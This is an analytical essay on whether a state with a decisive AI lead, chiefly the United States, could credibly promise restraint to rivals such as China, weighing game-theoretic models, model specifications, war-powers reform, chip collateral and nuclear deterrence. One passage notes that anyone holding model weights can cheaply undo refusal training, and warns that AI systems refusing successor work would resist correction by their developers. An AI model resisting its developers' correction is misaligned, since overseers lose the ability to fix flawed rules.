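Spending can't make a promise of restraint believable. Suppose a preventive war would leave the leading state 30 worse off. A restrained government would spend up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would spend up to 130, because avoiding the war also lets it exploit its advantage, which is worth 100 more to it than holding back. The aggressive government would therefore match any amount the restrained one was willing to spend. The spending also doesn't change what either government would do later,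 since the aggressive one still gains 100 by exploiting its advantage.

Reducible costs are more promising. A government incurs them at the start but recovers them if it behaves well, like a deposit. In the game, they restrain an aggressive government only if m is at least V, the same condition as for tying hands. Their advantage is that they don't depend on voters' anger or other countries' goodwill, although somebody must still be able to keep the deposit if the government misbehaves.

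A promise would reveal a government's intentions in one case. An aggressive government might fear that its rival would catch up if it left its advantage unused. If that prospect seemed at least as bad as war, and the penalty for breaking the promise were 130 or more, the government would rather fight now than make the promise. Its refusal would reveal that it was aggressive, but the rival would then face a war instead of being reassured.

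### What a doubtful rival needs

The rival can hold off attacking without being certain that the promise of restraint will be kept. If it would lose 30 from war and 100 from being trampled, it has no reason to attack as long as it puts the chance of being trampled at 30 per cent or less. Patell and Guest use this rule to show the danger of a change in leaders' aims. They calculate that the rival will attack despite the promise if a restrained government has more than a 30 per cent chance of turning aggressive.

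That calculation holds only if the penalty is too small to stop the changed government. With V at 100 and m at 120, even an aggressive successor would hold back, but one that valued domination at 150 would not. The two obstacles are therefore closely related, because a large enough penalty overcomes both, while any smaller one leaves the rival relying on the character of people who may not yet be in office.

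The same rule explains why Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases than about the worst one. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would use it to trample anyone. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 80, 80 and 60 per cent. The chance of all three is then about 38 per cent, and the rival attacks. If a modest American measure lowers the last figure to 45 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 29 per cent, and the rival waits. If the rival were certain of the first two, the last figure would have to fall from 60 per cent to 30 for it to wait. The rival may also expect the American advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise only has to hold until it catches up.

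### Guarantees that remove the option

The United States could try to make trampling impossible rather than penalise it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. American developers might build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or that have those abilities but refuse to use them even when the government orders it.

Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and even if they could, a rival would have trouble confirming it. The rival would need to know that the systems it knew about were safe and that no others existed. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. To rule out unknown systems, the rival might have to track most of the computing power in the United States.

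Even an AI system that refused every military request could help invent something in chemistry or electronics that the armed forces later turned into a weapon. It might also help build a successor without the guarantee. Each generation could refuse such work, but then AI systems would resist correction by their own developers, which is dangerous if the original rules were mistaken or malicious.

### The concrete measures

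Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, and they suggest combining several. They regard the last three in the table as speculative and very unlikely to win American support today.

| Measure | What a rival could check | How the United States could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications | The published text, and how public models respond | Retrain the model, or use a different one for military work |
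| Hardware limits on what AI systems can do | Chips that it is allowed to inspect | Use undeclared chips, or make weapons from ordinary research |
| War-powers reform | The law and the votes for it | Read the law narrowly, act in secret, or repeal it |
| Chips held abroad as collateral | How many chips are there, and who guards them | Build more at home, or seize the chips during an attack |
| Weapons that can fire only in defence | Weapons that it is allowed to examine | Fool the sensors, remove the locks, or use other weapons |
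| Automatic penalties | The trigger and what it controls, with access to both | Disable the trigger, or build replacements outside the scheme |

#### Model specifications

Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how they want their AI to behave. The aim is to make models more likely to refuse to help violate that sovereignty. Leading developers already publish rules relevant to this proposal.

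Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly explains what its model, Claude, should weigh in making decisions, but also lists a few things Claude should never do. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes a passage in which Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks. This instruction could cover a president who wanted help subjugating China, but only if his plan counted as illegitimate. An elected government with congressional approval would presumably think its war was legitimate.

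OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the company's rules around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes faithfulness to intent as the foundation. A rival would find that less reassuring if the intent belonged to a president planning an attack, so it would want to know how far harm minimization limits a government's orders. OpenAI has also stated a more general aim relevant to domination, saying in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it did not want AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few".

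These documents give a rival some information about what the developers want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, which suggests that the company's stated aims are fairly stable. But the Chinese report notes that OpenAI admits its current models do not fully meet the new specification. Lawfare, writing about Claude, cites Anthropic's own research to argue that even developers can't see clearly how their models work.

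A government could also use a model with different rules. BISI's *Claude's New Constitution* notes that Anthropic has acknowledged that different constitutions may govern different uses, so its promises to the public may not extend to national security work. *The Enlightened Absolutists* also objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces its own constitution and could rewrite it at any time.

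Patell and Guest propose that the government make such changes harder by adopting a public procedure for altering the specifications of the models it uses, auditing any removal of a safeguard, and limiting access to the altered models. These measures would create records and perhaps witnesses who could embarrass the government, but a rival would still have to trust the auditors.

#### Laws and appointments

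War-powers reform is easier for outsiders to check, because Congress votes in public and publishes its laws. Patell and Guest would at least require the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state, and they would tighten the exceptions for covert action. Congress could set a fixed deadline for reporting an operation, end the president's power to keep most members uninformed beyond 180 days, and require the president to notify more committees when an operation amounts to a use of force.

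Patell and Guest would also change the rules for special access programs, which protect the Pentagon's most secret weapons projects. The defence secretary can currently "waive" normal reporting for some of these and inform only a few people on the relevant congressional committees. Congress could forbid such waivers for weapons developed with AI. The president could declare that the United States will never launch a first strike, by which they mean a surprise attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. He could also appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty.

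A law would address the type shift problem better than an appointment or a presidential declaration, because a new president can't repeal it alone. A president could still evade it, as the disputes over Libya and Iran showed. The reforms could also backfire if a rival saw Washington writing special rules for AI weapons and concluded that such weapons were nearly ready.

#### Hardware limits

Some engineers have proposed building controls into AI chips to enforce agreed limits on the systems the chips run. These controls would be harder to remove than a written rule, and inspectors could in principle test the chips. But the technology may take several years to develop. A rival would also need to know that the United States had no large stock of ordinary chips, so it would still have to search for hidden data centres. Chips that allowed general scientific research would also allow research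 that led to weapons.

#### Chips held abroad

Washington could give a third party something valuable as collateral, which the third party would keep or destroy if the United States attacked. Money would work poorly because the United States would eventually get it back, and an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest AI chips. The United States could house many of them in a country it had little control over and keep using them remotely, so it would never need to ask for them back.

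A rival could count the chips, and the loss would be concrete. But the collateral has to be worth at least V to restrain an aggressive government, and a stock of chips worth 120 today might be worth very little to a country that could build far better ones. Patell and Guest suggest adding more over time, or using historical treasures, which AI would not make more plentiful.

The host would also have to be willing to carry out the penalty against a country with a decisive advantage, and able to do so before American forces recovered the chips or disabled the host's controls. The United States would have to believe the host's threat, too. The scheme would at least force an attacker to strike the rival and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

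#### Weapons that fire only in defence

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed "active shields" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. These weapons would have built-in limits that let them fire only in response to an attack. States already lock nuclear weapons so that no individual can launch one without authorisation, but those locks don't restrain the government that holds the codes.

The rival would have to confirm that the locks worked, that nobody could remove them, and that most of the American arsenal had them. The weapons would also need to detect an attack without error. An American government that wanted to strike first might feed them false evidence of an attack, while its enemy might try to hide a real one. A simpler rule, such as making a missile shut down when it enters certain airspace, would be easier to build and check because it depends only on the missile's location.

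Even if perfect locks limited American weapons to defense, a rival might still fear them because they could make a first strike safer for the United States. A shield that shot down only incoming missiles, for example, could protect the country from retaliation after it had attacked with other weapons.

#### Automatic penalties

An automatic penalty would disable something important if the United States launched a first strike. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that would cut power to crucial military data centres. They compare it to snapback, the procedure that restored UN sanctions on Iran. Snapback offers some evidence that such a mechanism can work, but less evidence that it could bind the United States, because the country it could punish was Iran.

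Such a switch would give other countries a strong incentive to trigger it falsely. Washington would want an override, because without one a faulty sensor could shut down part of the American military during a crisis. But a rival would fear that an aggressive American government would use the override. Patell and Guest note that Chinese hackers may already have an unofficial version of the switch, because a group known as Volt Typhoon has broken into American infrastructure. If so, China can punish the United States without relying on an American promise, though American engineers are trying to remove the hackers' access.

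Progress on any of these measures would create another risk. If Washington could bind itself convincingly, rivals could threaten it to obtain further commitments. After it promised not to destroy other states, for example, they might demand a promise about Taiwan. Washington would then share its rivals' worry about what the other side will demand next. Patell and Guest leave open how to keep such demands reasonable.

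### What outsiders could see in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had kept the discoveries from the public but had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

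American agencies had announced three days earlier that the findings existed, but had not named the algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, described specialists using hints to work out what was broken, such as which algorithms the official guidance told operators to replace. He added that only people with access to classified information could say whether the National Security Agency had already known about the weaknesses.

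Neither source discusses promises between states, but the episode suggests that a rival could check very little about American restraint. Two companies and the US government knew of an ability that could matter greatly for espionage for some time before the public did. A foreign government could not tell from the announcement which systems were vulnerable, how long Washington had known, or whether American agencies had used the weaknesses in the meantime. Publishing the methods would have helped attackers, so even a government with nothing to hide had good reason to keep them secret.

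The announcement is also modest evidence of restraint. A government that wanted to exploit the weaknesses for as long as possible would not have urged everyone to replace the affected cryptography. But the announcement can't show that the companies found nothing else, which is the kind of negative claim a rival would most want to verify. Foreign intelligence services may know more than the outside experts did, but they would still need to know much more to rule out secret systems across the whole country.

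### Relying less on promises

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which depends less on American promises. The United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would also use its new abilities with restraint, gather better intelligence and keep up with the best AI elsewhere. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges to be enough, so he relies mainly on resilience. The United States would disperse, conceal and protect its AI infrastructure and prepare the rest of society to function under attack.

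He draws on the Cold War, when each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither could gain by striking first. He argues that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project has the opposite effect, because it makes early attacks part of normal policy. If both countries could survive an attack and respond, neither would need to be sure of the other's intentions.

But Mazarr's plan would mainly make the United States more resilient, and would do little to protect China. If China were falling behind, stronger American defences would take away one of its few means of slowing the United States, so China might act before those defences were finished. Concealing data centres would also make it harder for the United States to prove that it had no secret AI systems. The strategy would be more reassuring if China took similar steps. Both countries would have time to do this if AI advanced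 as gradually as Mazarr expects.

Other American planning could also make his pledge less believable. In August 2026, CNAS recommended that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Governments plan for many things they never do, but Chinese officials would probably notice this exercise.

Two other American proposals appeared in 2026. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, shares Mazarr's emphasis on resilience. It proposes that the United States neither try to win the race nor slow it down, but prepare to ride out the arrival of AGI however it happens, by strengthening its AI industry and preparing to counter rivals' new weapons. This would give Americans less reason to panic if China took the lead, but it offers China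 no particular assurance if the United States does.

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" differently in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy at home. They argue that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure, so it need not treat China's AI ambitions as an existential threat. A rival could see American troops leaving foreign bases and might take this as evidence of limited aims. But Lonergan and Jensen also expect drones to replace many soldiers without reducing American combat power. If the United States brought its troops home but could still strike anywhere, it would keep most of its ability to attack, and its voters would have less reason to object to an attack.

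Washington's remaining alternative is to avoid a decisive advantage by keeping American and Chinese AI roughly equal. Patell and Guest do not count this as restraint, although the chip controls they discuss could help maintain parity by holding back whichever country was ahead. If the balance lasted, each country could punish the other for breaking an agreement, so neither would have to trust a much stronger state.

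It is hard to know whether the two sides really are equal. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, which criticises the plan for mutual sabotage, warns that a government watching a rival's AI programme could miss an important advance or mistake ordinary work for a threat. The same errors could upset a negotiated balance. They might be less dangerous if the countries began close together, because a small hidden advance would be less likely to prove decisive. But for that to happen, the United States would have to give up part of its lead or share some of its technology, and American policy advice favours the opposite. CNAS recommends ensuring that American resources and technology do not help China develop AI at all.

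## Whether overwhelming superiority makes restraint more or less believable

The proposals for binding the United States assume that it would be harder to trust once it was dominant. There is also a serious case that dominance would make it easier to trust. A state that already has what it wants and has nobody to fear may leave others alone however strong it becomes. If it does so when nobody could force it to, others learn a great deal about its aims.

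### Why dominance could make a promise worthless

A dominant state loses little by making another demand, because it needs little from other countries and none of them can force it to keep its bargains. If it still keeps them, that is because it wants nothing more, and the target can't observe what it wants.

Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a state tries to reassure another only if the other could otherwise hurt it, for example by arming, containing it or attacking early. If the weaker side can do none of these things, the stronger side does better to exaggerate how much it wants and collect larger concessions. A dominant state may therefore stop trying to reassure anyone.

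A dominant state's allies might still punish it for breaking a promise to an enemy, because they depend on its promises too. Yoder thinks they would do so only if they disapproved of what it had done, mattered enough for their anger to hurt it, and had an alternative to the alliance. An ally that relies entirely on the dominant state for protection can't credibly threaten to leave.

In a commentary on American policy, Nuno Monteiro, who co-authored the survey experiment on China, wrote that the United States must persuade its foes that it will punish them "if and only if they defy us". Military power can make the punishment believable, but it cannot assure foes that they will be spared if they comply.

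### The American advance into North Korea

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States led a United Nations force to drive the invaders back across the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. After a landing at Inchon in September reversed the course of the war, Washington decided to occupy the North as well. Christensen, whom Cebul and colleagues cite, blames this advance for Mao's disbelief in later American promises. On his reading, the United States enlarged its aims once it was winning, as a strong coercer is always tempted to do.

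The American promises of restraint were explicit but came late. Chinese troops were already fighting in Korea when President Harry Truman said on 16 November 1950 that the United States had "never at any time entertained any intention to carry hostilities into China", in a statement held by the Truman Library (1950). His advisers were unsure what else to offer. At a meeting whose record is also in the Truman Library, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that some kind of UN assurance might gain time. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief, doubted that anything would satisfy the Chinese.

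Chinese and Russian documents complicate Christensen's account. Kim (2016), in *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited*, shows that Mao wanted to fight well before the Americans crossed the parallel. On 2 July, Premier Zhou Enlai told Stalin that China would send troops if the Americans crossed. Ten days later Mao told a North Korean general that 320,000 soldiers were ready to go if North Korea wished, and he no longer required that the Americans cross first. Kim finds that Mao's reasons were partly domestic. The war, and Truman's decision to send a fleet to the Taiwan Strait, had set off bank withdrawals, panic buying and rumours that the new Communist government would fall. A quick North Korean victory would have helped to steady the government.

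The crossing on 7 October did not settle the matter either. On 11 October, Zhou agreed with Stalin that China would stay out, and Mao confirmed this the next day. The Chinese leadership reversed the decision on the 13th. Kim argues that Chinese leaders expected the Americans to halt at a line across North Korea, from Pyongyang to Wonsan, once Chinese troops arrived, so that China could secure the far north without a fight. If Kim is right, they thought force could restrain the Americans, even though they did not trust American promises of restraint.

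Mao's distrust therefore predated the American advance, but Kim's evidence also supports the argument that power undermines promises. On 4 August, when the Americans were still confined to a corner of South Korea, Mao told his colleagues that if they won the war they would "become conceited and pose a threat to us". He was predicting how victory would change American aims. Truman could have been sincere about his intentions in November without answering that fear.

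### Aims that do not grow with power

Mao assumed that a stronger United States would want more. Schultz and Goemans (2019), in *Aims, claims, and the bargaining model of war*, give a reason to doubt that states generally behave this way. They observe that governments rarely bargain over everything they might be able to take. Instead, governments claim particular places within definite limits, because more land would bring them little or because its people would be hard to absorb and control.

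In Sechser's simplest model, a stronger coercer demands more. If war would do the target harm worth 0.1 of what it holds, a coercer with an even chance of winning demands 0.6 of it, and one with an 80 per cent chance demands 0.9. But a coercer that wants only 0.2 demands 0.2 in both cases. Growing stronger makes its threat more believable without changing what it will demand next.

In standard models, a small demand makes a threat less credible, because a determined state would have asked for more. Schultz and Goemans show that when some states have limited aims, a state can make a small demand and still be willing to fight for it. The resulting bargain can survive changes in the balance of power.

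They tested the idea on territorial disputes between 1947 and 2000. The size of a state's claim was only weakly related to its relative power, and did not change even when that power changed dramatically. States that claimed less were also more likely to get something. In an earlier example from Yoder, the United States had several disputes with Britain in the Western Hemisphere in the late nineteenth century. The United States got its way in them as it grew stronger, and the two countries then found that they largely agreed on broader questions.

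These findings are the best evidence that a powerful state's promises can still be believable, but they concern land. Governments usually justify a claim to land by pointing to an old border or a shared language, which limits how much they can plausibly ask for. A demand that a country disarm, change its government or stop developing AI has no obvious limit. The changes in power after 1947 also never gave any state a decisive advantage over all the others. And if AI made it cheaper to police a conquered population, it would weaken one of the reasons states limit their aims.

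The target must also be able to tell that the coercer's aims are limited. Yoder distinguishes how much a state wants from how badly it wants it. The most successful coercer would want little but want it badly, so that the target believed both its threat and its promise of restraint. A state with larger aims therefore has reason to pretend they are limited. Nazi Germany explained its expansion in the 1930s as the reunion of ethnic Germans, which seemed to imply that it would stop once they were reunited. Yoder's current example is the South China Sea, where China may want natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national prestige. The United States would find some of these aims much more threatening than others, but China's conduct there is consistent with all of them.

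### Fear and greed

States also attack because they are afraid, as Stalin may have been when he annexed the Baltic states in 1940. A state with no dangerous rival lacks that motive, and it can show restraint at less risk. Yoder points out that if even a peaceful state has other enemies, it makes itself less safe by cutting its forces or passing up an easy conquest.

But superiority does not always make a government feel secure. The United States was vastly stronger than Iraq in 2003 and still invaded, partly because it feared weapons that Iraq no longer had. A dominant state may also fear losing its lead. Schub argues in *Unfair Fights* that the more unequal two states are to begin with, the smaller the shift in power needed to undermine bargaining and make preventive war likely. If he is right, a state with a large but shrinking lead could be more dangerous than one with a small but stable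 lead.

Rapid growth from AI might also make a leading state less inclined to exploit its rival, but only if the main deterrents are ones that wealth does not weaken, such as soldiers' deaths or the risk of nuclear retaliation. Suppose that a state with an income of 100 could extract 10 from its rival at a financial cost of 5. Once its income reaches 1,000, the gain and the cost each matter only about a tenth as much, so exploiting the rival is as worthwhile as before. Growth also has little effect on a government that wants something other than wealth. The Chinese Communist Party has more reason to fear that the United States would try to remove it from power than that the United States would plunder China.

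### What restraint reveals

A state that behaves well while others can punish it may have no choice. Yoder argues that a rising state will usually cooperate whatever its aims, because a hostile act would provoke opposition while it was still vulnerable. China followed most American-led rules in the early 2000s, but American observers couldn't tell whether it was content with those rules or waiting until it was stronger. States reveal most about their aims when they are most powerful, because they then face the fewest constraints.

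To illustrate how large the difference can be, suppose the target thinks the stronger state is equally likely to have limited or unlimited aims, and that a state with limited aims always holds back.

| Situation of the stronger state | Chance that it holds back if its aims are unlimited | Target's belief in limited aims after seeing it hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Others can punish it | 90% | 53% |
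| Nobody can punish it | 20% | 83% |

The better evidence of a state's restraint is how it behaves once it is dominant, but by then the target can do little if that behaviour is bad. The state's good behaviour reveals least while the target can still hurt it, because that is when the state has most reason to reassure the target.

A worried state can try to learn a rising state's intentions sooner. It might pull back from one region and watch what the rising state does there without opposition. It might also contain the rising state to a limited extent, however that state behaves. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, Yoder (2019) finds that limited containment gives a hostile state less reason to pretend to be friendly, because it will meet some opposition anyway. But a state has to be fairly strong to contain a rival.

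Chinese officials can also judge how the United States would use a decisive lead by looking at how it treats the many countries it already overwhelmingly outmatches. Its treatment of a country that can't retaliate may be better evidence than its treatment of China. By that test, the American attacks on Iran during negotiations were a bad sign.

### Bismarck's Germany

Cebul and colleagues cite Otto von Bismarck as an example of a leader with a reputation for restraint. He had to persuade his own side to earn it. When Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, the Prussian king and generals wanted Austrian land, and Bismarck talked them out of it. Thirteen years later, Austria-Hungary became Germany's ally. Victory over France in 1871 had made Germany the strongest state on the continent, and Bismarck then presented it as a satisfied power and used treaties to keep France isolated.

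Bismarck's restraint had limits. Prussia annexed several of the German states that had sided with Austria in 1866, and in 1871 it took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France. The French never accepted that loss, while Austria, which had lost no land to Prussia, was reconciled. This fits the idea that a victor's restraint reassures the loser, although Austria-Hungary also wanted German support against Russia.

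The case is weaker evidence about overwhelming superiority, because Germany never had it. In 1875, when German newspapers and officials hinted at a new war against a recovering France, Britain and Russia warned Germany off. Bismarck knew that the other powers could combine against him, so he behaved well partly because they could punish Germany. His good behaviour was also a poor guide to what came later. In 1890 Emperor William II forced him out, and the new government let a secret treaty with Russia lapse. Patell and Guest would call this change in German policy a type shift, and it took place within weeks of Bismarck's departure. France and Russia were allies by 1894.

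### Retaliation as a substitute for trust

A country with a second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons even after absorbing a nuclear attack. It can therefore refuse any intolerable demand, so it has less need to know what a coercer will want next. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more may win. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Yet the United States can't safely invade it and has not been able to make it disarm, despite having thousands more warheads.

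Nuclear weapons therefore cap L, the target's loss from later demands. In the earlier illustration, the target refused an overwhelming coercer because it expected to lose 0.74 by complying and 0.665 by refusing. If the target could retaliate, and this limited its later losses to 0.3 instead of 0.6, it would lose at most 0.5 by complying, even if it were certain that the coercer would make more demands. Because 0.5 is less than 0.665, it could comply without trusting the coercer at all.

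But the target's nuclear weapons would also make the coercer's threat less believable. If the target put the chance of punishment below about 71 per cent, it could no longer be sure that complying was safer, and its trust in the coercer's restraint would matter again. The ceiling also protects only what the target would risk nuclear war to keep. Fearon expects that a state with better AI might still take marginal territory from a nuclear opponent.

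A demand that would remove the target's ability to retaliate requires much more trust than the immediate loss suggests. Suppose a coercer asks a nuclear power to keep its submarines in port, a direct loss of only 0.05. Without the submarines, the target could not limit later demands and could lose the remaining 0.95. If it expects to lose 0.665 by refusing, it should comply only if it sees at least a 35 per cent chance that the coercer will leave it alone. The target in the earlier illustration put that chance at only 10 per cent. Complying would also remove its only means of punishing a broken promise.

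A demand to stop developing AI would be of this kind if the leader's AI could eventually defeat the target's nuclear forces.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Fearon thinks a successful disarming strike is very unlikely. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and aircraft at almost the same moment, through thousands of steps that could each go wrong. It could never rehearse the whole operation, so even a very capable AI system would have no real test data for estimating the chance of success. The defender could also add decoys, move its weapons at random or hide warheads inside the attacker's own country, where missile defences would be useless against them.

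The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that a large lead in AI could make an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces feasible by the mid-2030s. AI would make satellites and interceptors cheap enough for the leader to build in enormous numbers. The leader would attack without warning in peacetime, when most of the other side's weapons are in known places and only a few submarines are at sea, and shoot down whatever survived. Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to prepare, and that it could answer each countermeasure faster than its opponent could devise another. If the leader revealed its superiority, the weaker side might surrender without a fight. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, likewise warns that countries with weaker AI would struggle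 to build countermeasures quickly enough.

Much of the disagreement is about how fast each side could adapt. The blog post predicts that AI will automate much of software and design work only in the mid-2030s, a date that already looks too late for software. But its plan also calls for about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and a rival would see the launches even if it didn't know their purpose. The post considers only technical feasibility, and it concedes that a country can usually preserve its ability to retaliate more easily than an opponent can build a defence against retaliation. A country that feared a surprise attack could also keep more submarines at sea and disperse its launchers. Fearon's point about testing is also hard to answer, because the attacker would be risking its own cities on a system it had never tried.

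A weaker state would have reason to worry long before its opponent was sure of success. If it had expected hundreds of its warheads to get through and now expected only a few, it might doubt that its threat to use them would still deter. Fearon accepts that AI might weaken nuclear forces as now deployed, and that the effort to restore them could be dangerous. Brundage, in the same collection, warns that a government may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes its deterrent is about to fail. Even if Fearon is right in the long run, the stronger state's promises could matter a great deal while its rival was rebuilding.

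### When each position holds

New or growing dominance is the kind most likely to undermine a promise of restraint, because the leader does not yet have a record of passing up chances to exploit others. The promise is harder to believe if the leader's demands have no obvious limit, or if meeting them would leave the target less able to resist. The target has still more reason to doubt it after seeing the leader's aims expand with success, as happened in the Korean War.

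Restraint is easier to believe when a state has long been dominant without exploiting weaker countries, when it wants something specific and would not want more of it as it grew stronger, and when it does not fear being overtaken. In the survey experiment, China's record affected trust more than its military superiority did, although the experiment considered superiority in only one region.

A fast-growing American lead in AI would fall mostly under the first set of conditions. China would have no record of how the United States behaves with that much power, and the most relevant evidence, from Iraq, Libya and Iran, is not reassuring. China could survive misjudging American intentions as long as its nuclear forces were secure. A large American missile shield would make such a mistake more dangerous, so a verifiable limit on interceptors in orbit might reassure Beijing more than a general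 promise of restraint.
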